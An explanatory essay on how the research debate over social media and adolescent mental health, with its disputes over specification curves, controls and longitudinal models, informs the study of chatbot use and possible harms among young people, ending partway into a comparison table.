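# What the dispute over social media and youth mental health teaches about studying chatbot harms

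## The dispute, the products and the basic measures

Since about 2017, psychologists have argued over whether social media harms young people's mental health. Depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers rose in the United States and several other Western countries during the 2010s, in the same years that most teenagers began carrying smartphones with access to Instagram and Snapchat. Psychologists disagree about whether one change caused the other and what sort of evidence could show it. AI chatbots, programs that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language, now raise a similar question, and researchers are studying them with much the same surveys and experiments.

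Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, brought the case against social media to a wide audience in 2017 with her book *iGen*. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his research partner Zachary Rausch have since become its best-known advocates. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that heavy use (five or more hours a day) over a long period raises the risk of depression and anxiety, often more for girls than for boys. They also cite direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. They argue that young people's own accounts, company documents, surveys and experiments all support the same conclusion, so a weakness in one kind of evidence does not invalidate the whole case.

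The psychologists Amy Orben of Cambridge, Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, take the other side. Orben and Przybylski replied that the link between technology use and wellbeing is very small in some of the same surveys Twenge had used. Odgers stressed that teenagers who are already struggling may go online more. They worry that a weak link, which could run in either direction, is a poor basis for laws, and that a confident story about phones draws attention away from other causes of distress. Their arguments do not show that social media is safe. Orben and Przybylski have since written separately on how to repair the field.

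### Product safety and historical trends

Part of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. Haidt and Rausch distinguish two. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of a product puts its users at substantial risk now. The historical trends question is whether the spread of a product changed a whole population's mental health.

A person can say yes to one and no to the other. Haidt and Rausch cite an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. A parent could read that figure, conclude that Instagram is dangerous for a 13-year-old, and still think that the rise in teenage depression after 2012 came mostly from something else, such as doctors screening for it more often.

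Haidt and Rausch conclude against social media on both questions, and they use one answer to support the other. Harm to millions of teenagers each year, they argue, is large enough to count as evidence of a change in the population. That inference needs more evidence, because a count of present harm doesn't show how much of it is new or what else changed in the meantime. They accept that today's surveys and experiments cannot settle the history on their own, so they add international trends. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. Such a broad decline is consistent with social media as the cause, but also with anything else that spread quickly across borders.

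Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide on the balance of probabilities, as a civil court would, because they think a false alarm would do little harm, since children would wait until 16 or so to open an account. They also set benefits aside, arguing that a product can please most of its users and still harm a substantial share of them. Both choices need further justification before they are applied to chatbots. *AI can be a bridge to care*, from the Jed Foundation, an American suicide prevention charity, describes a survey of young people's use of AI for their mental health in which 65% reported turning to it because they had no one they trusted. If that is right, taking the product away could do some of them considerable harm, and a fair test has to count that harm.

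The historical question is still new for chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a decade after teenage depression began rising, so chatbots did not start that trend, whatever effect they may have on the mental health of populations.

### Companion chatbots and assistant chatbots

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association, names Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. An assistant chatbot is a general-purpose product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, that some people also use for emotional support. Companies also build a small group of apps specifically for wellbeing.

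The type of AI product is a weak guide to how people use it. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, published in July 2025 by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's online safety, found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only about one in three had used one for social interaction or relationships. People also turn to other AI products for emotional support. In the Jed Foundation's survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for that purpose. A study of companion apps alone would therefore miss much of the emotional use, while a study of "AI use" in general would not separate it from uses such as homework.

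### How many young people use chatbots

Trying a chatbot is now common among American teenagers. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a story by the broadcaster NPR, covered two separate surveys in October 2026. In one, Common Sense Media (2026) questioned a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that 65% used AI in their free time. The group's own summary, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), reports that the share who had used a chatbot rose with age, from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds. Among teenagers, 47% used AI at least weekly.

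The other survey, by the Jed Foundation, covered 5,500 students, and NPR reported that 90% of them had used a chatbot. An earlier preview of the results (The Jed Foundation, 2026) said that four in five students used some type of AI. The students attended 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the charity's programmes, so neither figure represents students nationwide.

Even figures from a single organisation can seem to clash. In June 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 used AI, 21 points above its October figure for the same ages. The October questions were about free time, so that figure leaves out children who use ChatGPT only for schoolwork, whom the June figure includes. The lower October figure therefore does not show that children stopped using AI over the summer.

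Young people still spend less time with AI than on social media. Those who had used AI on the day before the October survey spent about an hour with it, whereas Haidt and Rausch put the average American teenager's social media use at nearly five hours a day. But daily use of AI is already common. In a Pew Research survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025, nearly one-third said they used chatbots daily (Engadget, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*).

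Emotional use is much harder to measure. The lowest figure comes from *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), which found that 2.7% of 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, had used an assistant chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports a figure about nine times as high. It found that 25% of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used AI chatbots for this purpose in the past year.

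Age explains only a small part of the difference. Just over half of the students in the Okechukwu sample were in the 11-to-14 school stage. Even if none of them had used a chatbot for support, and every user came from the older 44%, the rate among those older students would be only about 6%. The sampling also differed, because the schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and joined through local authorities rather than by random selection.

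The framing of the question probably made more difference. Okechukwu and colleagues used a questionnaire about where students had found mental health support, with AI as one option in a list that ran from websites to specialist services. Many other researchers start from AI and ask what people do with it. Okechukwu and colleagues think their approach may have produced a lower estimate. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He might not tick "mental health support", but he could hardly say no to a question about using chatbots when feeling sad, nervous or stressed, which is how HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* describes the behaviour behind an American figure of 19.2%. Framing can't explain the whole difference, since the Youth Endowment Fund's figure also concerns mental health support, although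 it is listed among forms of online support only.

Looser wording raises the number further. Nearly three in five of the students surveyed by the Jed Foundation had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Taken literally, that wording would cover a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed. Only a little more than one in ten of the same students talked to AI for companionship.

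Some figures also leave out the people who never use AI. Lamplighter (2026), a local newspaper, reports from Common Sense Media's June survey that 37% of users had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI program, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. Figures also depend on the survey date. Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots* covers a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 from February and March 2025, in which 13.1% had sought mental health advice from AI. By November the same research team had the 19.2% figure, a rise of almost half. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, cites a review in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, a spread the review attributed to inconsistent definitions.

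The 2.7% is best treated as a low estimate of the use that teenagers themselves regard as getting help, and the three in five as a generous count of every use that coincides with a bad mood. Neither figure measures whether that use harmed or benefited the teenagers.

### Seven terms

A *correlation* is a tendency for people who score higher on one measure to score higher, or lower, on another. Researchers usually express it as a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. For example, the Jed Foundation's students who used AI for companionship tended to be lonelier than those who did not, so companionship use and loneliness were correlated.

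The *standard deviation* (SD) is roughly how far scores in a group typically fall from the average. The English students' average age was 14.0 years, with an SD of 1.9, so most were within about two years of 14. Researchers use the SD as a common unit for scales that are scored differently. Okechukwu and colleagues found that a student who scored one SD higher on a questionnaire about depression and anxiety had 46% higher odds of using a chatbot for support, with nine other factors held constant. For a student whose chance would otherwise be 2.7%, that means a chance of roughly 3.9%.

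That result has two possible explanations in which chatbots do no harm. One is *reverse causation*, in which distress leads to more use rather than use to distress. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that her data could not show whether AI use worsened students' mental health or whether students in distress turned to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects that both happen, with unhappy children seeking out chatbots that may then make them feel worse.

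A *confounder* influences both the use of a technology and mental health, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Serious violence could be a confounder. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 38% of teenage victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of teenagers with no such experience. The victims were also far more likely to have self-harmed or thought about suicide. Violence could explain both differences even if the chatbots had no effect on mental health. Researchers can adjust for a confounder statistically, but only if they measured it.

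A *randomised trial* deals with unmeasured differences between people. The researcher assigns them to conditions by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and treatment. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 400 lonely volunteers, gives a companion chatbot to those who get heads and a puzzle app to the rest, and compares the groups' loneliness a month later. Prior distress can't explain a large gap between the groups, because it didn't affect who got the chatbot.

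A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researchers' control that changes exposure for some people and not others, nearly as if by chance. One such event was the withdrawal of Ash, a wellbeing chatbot, from the British market. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* is a survey of where people turned for support afterwards. To estimate how losing Ash affected them, a researcher would also need data on similar users in a country where the app stayed available.

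The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. It specifies which change, in whom, compared with what, and over what time. "The effect of social media on students" is too vague to be one. Haidt and Rausch describe a study, led by Leonardo Bursztyn, in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month. When most others on campus would give it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, pay for this to happen. Quitting alone and quitting together are different changes, so a trial of one does not measure the effect of the other.

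### Three differences between the technologies

Chatbot conversations are mostly one-to-one, whereas teenagers on social media see each other's posts, and someone who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay. Researchers call it spillover when one person's treatment changes other people's outcomes. Because a chatbot probably causes less of it, a trial that assigns individuals comes closer to measuring what would happen if everyone's use changed. Some spillover may remain, since a girl who confides in Replika may confide less in her best friend, and the trial won't measure the effect on the friend.

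A chatbot service can also record the exposure word for word, including what the user wrote, what the model replied and when. A researcher with access to these transcripts could separate an hour of algebra from an hour of talk about self-harm. Studies of social media have typically relied on hours per day, which doesn't distinguish time spent looking at a cousin's holiday photographs from time spent being bullied. But access to chatbot transcripts is difficult because the companies hold them and the users wrote in private, although families suing over deaths have already put some before the courts.

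Finally, the model behind a product can change without notice. Okechukwu and colleagues collected their last answers in May 2025 and published in October 2026, and they expect that the number of users and the way people use chatbots have both changed since. The problem is worse for trials, because if a company replaces the model halfway through, volunteers who join before and after the change receive different treatments under the same brand name. Social media companies change their feeds too, but a user's friends are still there after an update, whereas a chatbot's model produces every reply. A sudden change can also help researchers, because users did not choose when it happened.

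## Two readings of the same teenage surveys

In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents and concluded that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt, Lozano and Cummins applied the same method to the same surveys and found a substantial link between social media use and poor mental health among girls. They reproduced the 2019 results when they used the 2019 settings, so the difference did not come from an arithmetical mistake. The two teams disagreed about which technology to count, how much weight to give parents' answers, whether to separate girls from boys, and which other factors to hold constant.

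### Running every defensible analysis

American students fill in two of the surveys, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and Monitoring the Future. The third, the Millennium Cohort Study, follows British children born around 2000, and its researchers question a parent as well as the teenager. All three contain many questions that could count as "well-being" or "technology use". Orben's *Improving Transparency*, the longer version of the 2019 paper in her doctoral thesis, shows that earlier researchers had combined the same Monitoring the Future questions differently to measure depression and self-esteem. In samples this large, even a correlation below 0.01 can be statistically significant, so a researcher who can choose among so many measures will nearly always find something to report.

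Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, a method that the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn and his colleagues devised. The researcher lists every defensible way of doing the analysis, runs them all, and orders the results from most negative to most positive.

The Youth Risk Behavior Survey allows 372 analyses. Its five questions about sadness and suicide give 31 possible combinations. Each can be scored in two ways, compared with three measures of technology use (electronic devices, television, or their average), and analyzed with or without controls. Monitoring the Future allows 40,966. The British survey has 24 suitable questions for teenagers and 25 for parents, which allow 603,979,752 analyses, or more than a trillion if every combination of controls is counted separately. Orben ran 20,004 of these, including every question on its own, the standard questionnaires, and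 a random selection of the other combinations.

Each analysis gives a standardised coefficient, which is the average difference in well-being, in SDs, between teenagers one SD apart in technology use. Without controls, it equals the correlation. The median coefficient was −0.035 in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, −0.005 in Monitoring the Future and −0.032 in the British data. So in the first survey, a teenager one SD above average in technology use typically scored about a thirtieth of an SD below average on well-being.

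Orben then checked whether chance could have produced these medians. She subtracted the estimated association from the well-being scores, so that the true association in the altered data was zero, and ran the whole procedure on 500 random resamples. None gave a larger median than the real data. The association was therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be too small to matter.

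Orben compared technology use with other things the surveys measured. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, average technology use had a coefficient of −0.049 and eating potatoes −0.042, while bullying had −0.212. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a more negative coefficient than technology use did. The New York Times and Forbes both reported the potato comparison.

The comparison with potatoes is weak evidence that technology is safe, because the size of an association doesn't show how much harm an activity does. In Orben's analysis of Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a coefficient of −0.182, more than 30 times as negative as the one for technology use. Unhappy teenagers may simply listen to more music, so few people would conclude that it does 30 times as much damage. The same caution applies to Twenge and Haidt's later finding that social media had a stronger link with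 girls' mental health than binge drinking or hard drugs did.

### Which technology, and whose answers

The two sides first debated this in 2020, in comments in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original paper. Twenge and her co-authors asked for several corrections, including separate results for social media and for each sex, and reported correlations of about −0.17 for girls and −0.07 for boys. Orben and Przybylski made some of the corrections, but their new figure of about −0.05 still covered screen time in general and both sexes together.

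In the 2022 paper, Twenge's team ran full specification curves with four changes. They examined each activity separately, so that television no longer counted towards the result for social media, and they analysed girls and boys separately. They also removed possible mediators from the controls and gave each well-being scale equal weight, so that a questionnaire with many subscales could not dominate. For girls' social media use, the median coefficients now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, or 1% to 6% of variance explained.

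The 2019 results already contained signs that these choices mattered. Orben broke down the British curve as follows:

| Analyses included | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All 20,004 | −0.032 |
| Social media use | −0.056 |
| Internet use at home | −0.070 |
| Weekday television | −0.043 |
| Electronic games | +0.013 |
| Well-being reported by the teenager | −0.046 |
| Well-being reported by the parent | about 0 |
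| Without controls | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.005 |

Each row fixes one choice but mixes the options for all the others, which is partly why no row reaches −0.11. The social media row, for example, includes boys, parents' answers and the disputed controls.

The 0.4% ceiling also suggests that the median coefficient concealed larger associations. Squaring that median, −0.032, gives 0.1% of variance, but the median share of variance explained in the British analyses was 0.4%. Positive and negative coefficients cancel in a median, whereas their squares are all positive. For parents' answers, the median coefficient was near zero, yet the median variance explained was 0.3%, roughly what coefficients of about 0.05 in both directions would give.

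Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, found much the same cancellation when they analysed two of the surveys independently. They estimated a separate result for each technology and each outcome, and averaged only over the choice of controls, with more weight on those that the data supported. In the American data, teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with those who did not use them. Heavy television viewing had no such link. (Odds are not the same as chances: if 15% of non-users had such thoughts, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean about 25% of heavy users, or 1.7 times as many.)

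The British results were stranger because the teenagers' reports and their parents' reports pointed in opposite directions. Teenagers who spent seven or more hours a day on social media had, by their own account, 2.72 times non-users' odds of depressive symptoms. These heavy users had, according to their parents, about half non-users' odds of serious difficulties overall, and lower odds of emotional problems in particular.

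Twenge's suggested explanation, on her web page *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small?*, is that parents did not know how much their children were suffering. She also objects that the 2019 paper included the parents' questionnaire in eight versions and each of the three teenage questionnaires only once, so that parents supplied 73% of the data. That figure is right for the standard questionnaires, but the main British curve also contained single questions and random combinations of questions. Orben's counts add up to 834 outcomes from parents and 833 from teenagers. Parents therefore supplied half the curve, which was still enough to pull the median towards zero.

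Orben suspects that the teenagers' answers overstate the link. When one person reports both hours of use and mood, anything that affects both answers, such as a bad week, can make them correlate. Researchers cannot rule out either explanation with these surveys alone. They would need a measure that came from neither the teenager nor the parent, such as a clinician's interview or the phone's record of use.

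Blending outcomes has the same effect in literature reviews. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* (Hall, 2024) makes the strongest case that the effect is negligible, and relies heavily on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. Across 1,279 results from 226 studies with 275,728 participants, they found an average correlation of 0.01 between social media use and well-being. As Haidt and Rausch point out, that average combines depression and anxiety with happiness, a sense of purpose and social connection. Hancock's team found correlations of 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety alone.

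Haidt and Rausch are right that 0.01 is the wrong number for a question about depression. But 0.13 doesn't measure whether social media is bad for people on balance, because it leaves out any outcome on which users do better. Neither number is much use for understanding 13-year-old girls on TikTok, since by Hall's account most of the evidence in such reviews concerns Facebook and American college students.

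### Choosing what to hold constant

In Orben's British results, the median coefficient was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. Family background may explain nearly all of the association, depending on what the controls are.

Suppose social media harms teenagers only by keeping them awake. A researcher who compares heavy and light users with the same amount of sleep will find no difference in depression, because she has held constant the step through which the harm occurs. Sleep is a mediator here, and controlling for it hides a real effect. Now suppose social media does no harm, but family rows both upset teenagers and drive them to their phones. The rows are a confounder, and if she doesn't control for them, social media will seem to cause depression. In both cases the association disappears when she adds the control, so she can't decide which result to believe from the statistics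 alone and has to know whether the variable she controlled for is a cause or a consequence of social media use.

Some of the British controls are safe to include, because a teenager's phone use cannot change her mother's ethnicity and is unlikely to change the household's income. But Orben also controlled for closeness to parents, time spent with the main carer and negative attitudes to school, which phone use could affect. A distant relationship with her parents might send a girl online, but hours online might also make the relationship more distant. If they do, the −0.005 estimate leaves out part of the harm. The −0.068 estimate has the opposite problem, because it doesn't adjust for any confounding.

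The two figures also describe different groups. Orben dropped anyone with a missing answer, so the typical analysis included 11,018 people when it had no controls and 6,566 when it did. Some of the fall may come from this change in the sample.

Some evidence suggests that the disputed controls do not account for the whole disagreement. Semken and Rossell controlled for closeness to parents, time with the carer and motivation at school, among other things, and still found the odds ratio of 2.72 for depressive symptoms. The link remained once they looked only at social media and the teenagers' own reports of depression.

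However, Semken and Rossell's method does not solve the problem of mediators. To show the problem with testing the median, they simulated data in which a control affected the outcome and the technology had no effect of its own. The coefficient was about 1 without the control and about 0 with it, so the median was about 0.5, and the test gave a false positive in essentially every run. This is a good argument against testing the median, but their equations generate the technology variable first and then build the control from it. If that order is read as cause and effect, the control is a mediator, and controlling for it would hide the technology's total effect of 1.

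Semken and Rossell make no causal claim, and they say that researchers need theory to choose their controls. The example shows why, since their method favours controls that predict the outcome well, and mediators often predict it well.

*Social media and youth mental health* (2024), which the communication researcher Douglas Parry co-wrote, uses simulations to argue against leaving out confounders. Other researchers have taken more care with mediators. In *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2019), Kelly, Zilanawala and colleagues studied 10,904 people aged 14 from the British cohort and treated sleep, online harassment, self-esteem and body image as possible steps between social media and depression. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, from a cohort study called SCAMP, reports a marked association that remained after the researchers separated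 out the part that ran through sleep.

Bullying is a harder case because a child bullied by classmates at 11 may retreat to the internet, and a child who goes online may meet bullies there. Kelly, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *What (if anything) is going on?*, decided not to control for bullying because it might be a mediator. They did control for emotional symptoms at age 11, three years before their first measure of social media use. Measuring a possible confounder early makes it less likely that social media use caused it, though a child may already have been using social media by then.

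### From coefficients to cases of depression

Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were too small to justify a change in policy. They based this partly on the share of variance explained, which is a poor guide to how many people are affected.

If 10% of teenagers in a group score above a clinical threshold for depression, and the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the threshold is 1.28 SDs above the average. If everyone's score rose by 0.2 SD, the threshold would be only 1.08 SDs above the new average, and about 14% of the group would be over it, or four more teenagers in every hundred. The change might be hard to notice in any one teenager.

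The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, that everyone shifts by the same amount, and that the shift is a causal effect. If one teenager in five worsened by a full SD and the others did not change, the average shift would still be 0.2 SD, but about 16% would end up over the threshold. If the change affected only cheerful teenagers far below the threshold, there might be almost no new cases. If distress causes the use, the coefficient cannot be used to estimate the number of extra cases.

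Converting a coefficient into a number of cases also requires assuming a change in use. If we assume, for comparison, that the coefficients are causal and that everyone's use rises by one SD, Orben's −0.035 would take the group from 10% above the threshold to 10.6%. Twenge and Haidt's range of −0.11 to −0.24 would take it to between 12.1% and 14.9%. Among a million teenagers, that is about 6,000 extra cases on Orben's figure and between 21,000 and 49,000 on theirs, at least three times as many. Even 6,000 is a lot of teenagers, so an effect that explains little of the variance can still matter.

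Haidt and Rausch also use this kind of conversion. On a well-being scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, they treat scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression, which would include just under 8% of people. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, the average improvement in one set of trials, would cut that to about 5%. They describe the change as a fall of roughly one-third, which here amounts to less than three percentage points. This conversion, too, assumes that everyone benefits equally.

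Hall looks at individual teenagers, citing an estimate that their device use would have to change by 5 hours and 8 minutes a day before a carer noticed a difference. If that is right, parents should not expect much from taking away half an hour of Instagram. That still leaves the policy question open, because a shift too small for any parent to notice can still move thousands of teenagers over a threshold.

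Twenge makes a different comparison, with childhood exposure to lead, which has a correlation of −0.11 with adult IQ. The comparison shows that a correlation of that size can matter. But people worry about lead because they have good reason to think it causes the damage, and a similar correlation for social media is not itself good reason to think that social media causes harm.

The opposite claim, that a doubled risk among heavy users shows harm, needs the same scrutiny. In the 2019 study of British 14-year-olds, girls who used social media for at least five hours a day had depressive symptom scores 50% higher than girls who used it for one to three hours. For boys the difference was 35%. Haidt and Rausch report from the same study that these heavy users were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

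The same data can show both a doubled risk and a tiny share of variance explained. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are heavy users. This is close to the real proportion: *Social media use and adolescent sleep patterns* (Scott, Biello and Woods, 2019) reports that 20.8% of the British cohort used social media for at least five hours a day. Suppose that 40 of the heavy users (20%) and 80 of the others (10%) are depressed. Heavy users then have twice the risk of depression, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.12, and heavy use explains 1.5% of the variance. Social media would account for 20 of the 120 cases, or one in six, if it caused all the excess depression among heavy users, and for none if the excess arose only because depressed teenagers went online more.

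So the doubling shows that heavy users are a group worth worrying about, but not why they are depressed. If higher odds of depression in the teenagers' answers were enough to show harm, then the lower odds of difficulties that Semken and Rossell found in parents' answers would be enough to show a benefit.

The size of the relative risk also depends on the comparison. For girls in the British cohort, Haidt and Rausch cite a ratio of 2.65 between heavy users of social media and those who used it for under an hour, while Twenge gives a threefold difference between heavy users and girls who did not use it. Neither ratio shows how many extra cases there were. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study that followed teenagers from year to year, reports that 6.3 more teenagers per 100 had high depressive symptoms among those who used social media for over two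 hours a day than among those who used it for under one.

### What both sides could have agreed first

Much of this argument took place after everyone had seen the results. Orben calculated that the choices in a 2017 paper by Twenge and colleagues gave a more negative result for social media than about 88% of the alternatives. Twenge's team objected to choices in the 2019 paper that brought the result closer to zero. Each observation gave one side a reason to suspect the other, though neither shows bad faith. Agreeing on the choices in advance would have removed some of that suspicion.

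For the British survey, the two teams could have defined the exposure as weekday hours on social media, separate from television and games, and fixed the comparison as five or more hours against less than one. The outcome could have been the teenager's score on the survey's depression questionnaire. They could also have reported the parent's rating of the teenager's emotional problems and said beforehand what they would conclude if the two measures gave different results. A chatbot survey also needs to separate companionship from homework, or combining them will dilute any association with companionship, as including television diluted the association with social media.

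The agreement should have included a test of whether girls, the obvious subgroup, differed from boys. Semken and Rossell found a stronger link with depression for girls when they used full scores, but no statistically significant difference between girls and boys when they divided teenagers at clinical cut-offs, perhaps because cut-offs lose information. In the same cohort, Kelly and colleagues found no difference between the sexes in the associations they followed to age 17.

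The main analysis could have controlled only for things that social media use was unlikely to have changed, such as sex, household income and emotional symptoms at age 11. A second analysis could have added closeness to parents, attitudes to school, sleep and bullying, so that readers could see how much controlling for them changed the result.

The hardest item is the smallest effect that would matter, which is easier to discuss as a number of cases than as a coefficient. Suppose the teams had set that threshold at one extra case per 100 teenagers for each SD of use, starting from 10%. On the assumptions above, that is a coefficient of about 0.055 in magnitude. Orben's overall median of −0.035 falls short of it, and Twenge and Haidt's entire range for girls exceeds it. If the teams had chosen five extra cases per 100, even −0.24 would have fallen just short. People who disagree about the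 threshold will go on disagreeing however good the data are, and it helps to know that before anyone runs an analysis.

Orben raises a practical objection to such agreements, because anyone can download the surveys and so no researcher can prove that she has not already looked. But Monitoring the Future is run every year and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey every two years. Both teams could have signed their terms before the next release and then run the same analysis on data that neither had seen. Even if they had agreed completely about one round of questionnaires, they could not have known from it whether the distress or the scrolling came first.

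## Following the same teenagers over time

To find out whether distress or heavy use came first, both sides turned to studies that question the same teenagers repeatedly. Odgers (2024) argued in *The great rewiring*, her *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, that the links in such studies do not suggest that social media causes depression. She wrote that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms "more often or in different ways from their healthy peers". Haidt replied eleven days later in his newsletter, After Babel, with *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic of Teenage Mental Illness*.

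The two effects could also occur together, or not at all.

### How a cross-lagged panel model works

Most of the studies in this exchange use a cross-lagged panel model. Researchers ask a group of teenagers about social media use and depression this year and again next year, and then fit two equations:

- depression next year = *a* × depression this year + *b* × use this year + everything else
- use next year = *c* × use this year + *d* × depression this year + everything else

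The numbers *a* and *c* measure how stable depression and use are. The forward path, *b*, tests Haidt's prediction that among teenagers equally depressed this year, the heavier users will be more depressed next year. The reverse path, *d*, tests Odgers's prediction that among teenagers with equal use this year, the more depressed ones will use social media more next year.

A lasting trait can make this model's results misleading. Suppose an anxious temperament correlates at 0.3 with both social media use and depression, and use and depression don't affect each other. Use and depression will still correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Because temperament lasts, this year's use will also correlate at 0.09 with next year's depression.

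Controlling for this year's depression removes only part of that link. If depression scores in successive years correlate at 0.6, *b* is about 0.036. If use is a little less stable, with a correlation of 0.5, *d* is about 0.045. In a sample of several thousand, both would be statistically significant, and a researcher might conclude that both effects are real and the reverse effect is stronger, even though neither exists.

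The random-intercept version of the model deals with this problem by estimating each teenager's usual levels of social media use and depression, then applying the same two equations to her yearly departures from those levels. A lasting temperament is part of her usual level, so it no longer distorts the paths. The forward path shows whether a girl who used social media more than usual one year was more depressed than usual the next.

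Separating the two kinds of difference can even reverse the link between use and depression. Imagine that Ana averages four hours of social media a day and a depression score of 12, while Beth averages one hour and a score of 6. In any year when either girl adds an hour a day, her score falls by a point. Comparing the two girls links more use with more depression, but following either girl over time links more use with less depression.

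### The studies each side cites

In their October 2025 After Babel article, *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, Alec McClean and Jacob Lebwohl review three studies that Odgers has cited and three that they see as supporting Haidt.

In *Nature*, Odgers relied on a study by Heffer and colleagues, who surveyed 597 Canadian schoolchildren twice, a year apart, and used the ordinary model. Among girls, depression predicted later use (a coefficient of 0.13), but use did not significantly predict later depression. Among boys, the coefficient for use predicting later depression was slightly larger, at 0.145, and its 95% confidence interval started at exactly zero. McClean and Lebwohl reasonably conclude that the boys' result is no evidence against Haidt. They also point out that early use correlated with later depression at about 0.25 in both sexes, but this is weaker support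 because the correlation doesn't account for how depressed the children already were.

Odgers cited two more studies in *The Atlantic* that May. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves, tracking changes within each person. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but active use did not predict later symptoms. McClean and Lebwohl object that "active use" meant activities such as chatting and sharing pictures, so the study did not test hours of scrolling. Their objection fairly limits what the study shows about harm, but the study still supports Odgers's claim, which included using the platforms "in different ways".

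Her other source was the meta-analysis by Hancock's team, which included 24 studies that followed people over time. For psychological distress, the forward path was −0.04 and the reverse path 0.00, and neither differed significantly from zero. Those studies also included adults, so they support neither claim about teenagers.

One study that supports Haidt's side, by Riehm and colleagues, followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. The US Surgeon General cited it in 2023 to say that teenagers who spent over three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. For problems such as depression and anxiety alone, McClean and Lebwohl give a risk ratio of 1.60 compared with no use, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 2.31.

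Riehm's team measured social media use at the second of three surveys and mental health problems at the third, and controlled for mental health at the first. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A girl who became depressed between the first two surveys might have used social media more as a result and still been depressed at the third. In the analysis, her increased use would appear to come before her depression.

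The other two studies draw on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) cohort, a long-term American study of children recruited at age 9 or 10. Grund and Luciana found that anxiety and depression at about nine and a half did not predict social media use four years later. That is evidence against Odgers's claim, although measurements taken four years apart would not show whether a 13-year-old goes online more during a bad few months.

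In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) used the random-intercept model on 11,876 children from the cohort, surveyed four times, a year apart. They expected effects in both directions. Social media use predicted later depressive symptoms over the second and third intervals, but not the first, and symptoms never predicted later use.

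McClean and Lebwohl conclude that all three of these studies found the forward link but not the reverse one. By their own descriptions, however, only Nagata's team tested both directions; Riehm's team tested only the forward direction, and Grund and Luciana tested only the reverse.

### Different answers from the same model

In December 2025, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues at the University of Manchester published *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, a larger study using the same type of model. They analysed three yearly surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, whose average age at the start was 12 years and 7 months, and found no significant path in either direction.

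An earlier British study, *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019), used survey data from 12,672 people aged 10 to 15, collected between 2009 and 2016. The researchers ran 2,268 versions of the analysis and reported medians. The outcome was life satisfaction, so a negative number in the study's row means that more social media use went with lower satisfaction.

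| Study | Link between people's usual levels | Use → later outcome | Outcome → later use |
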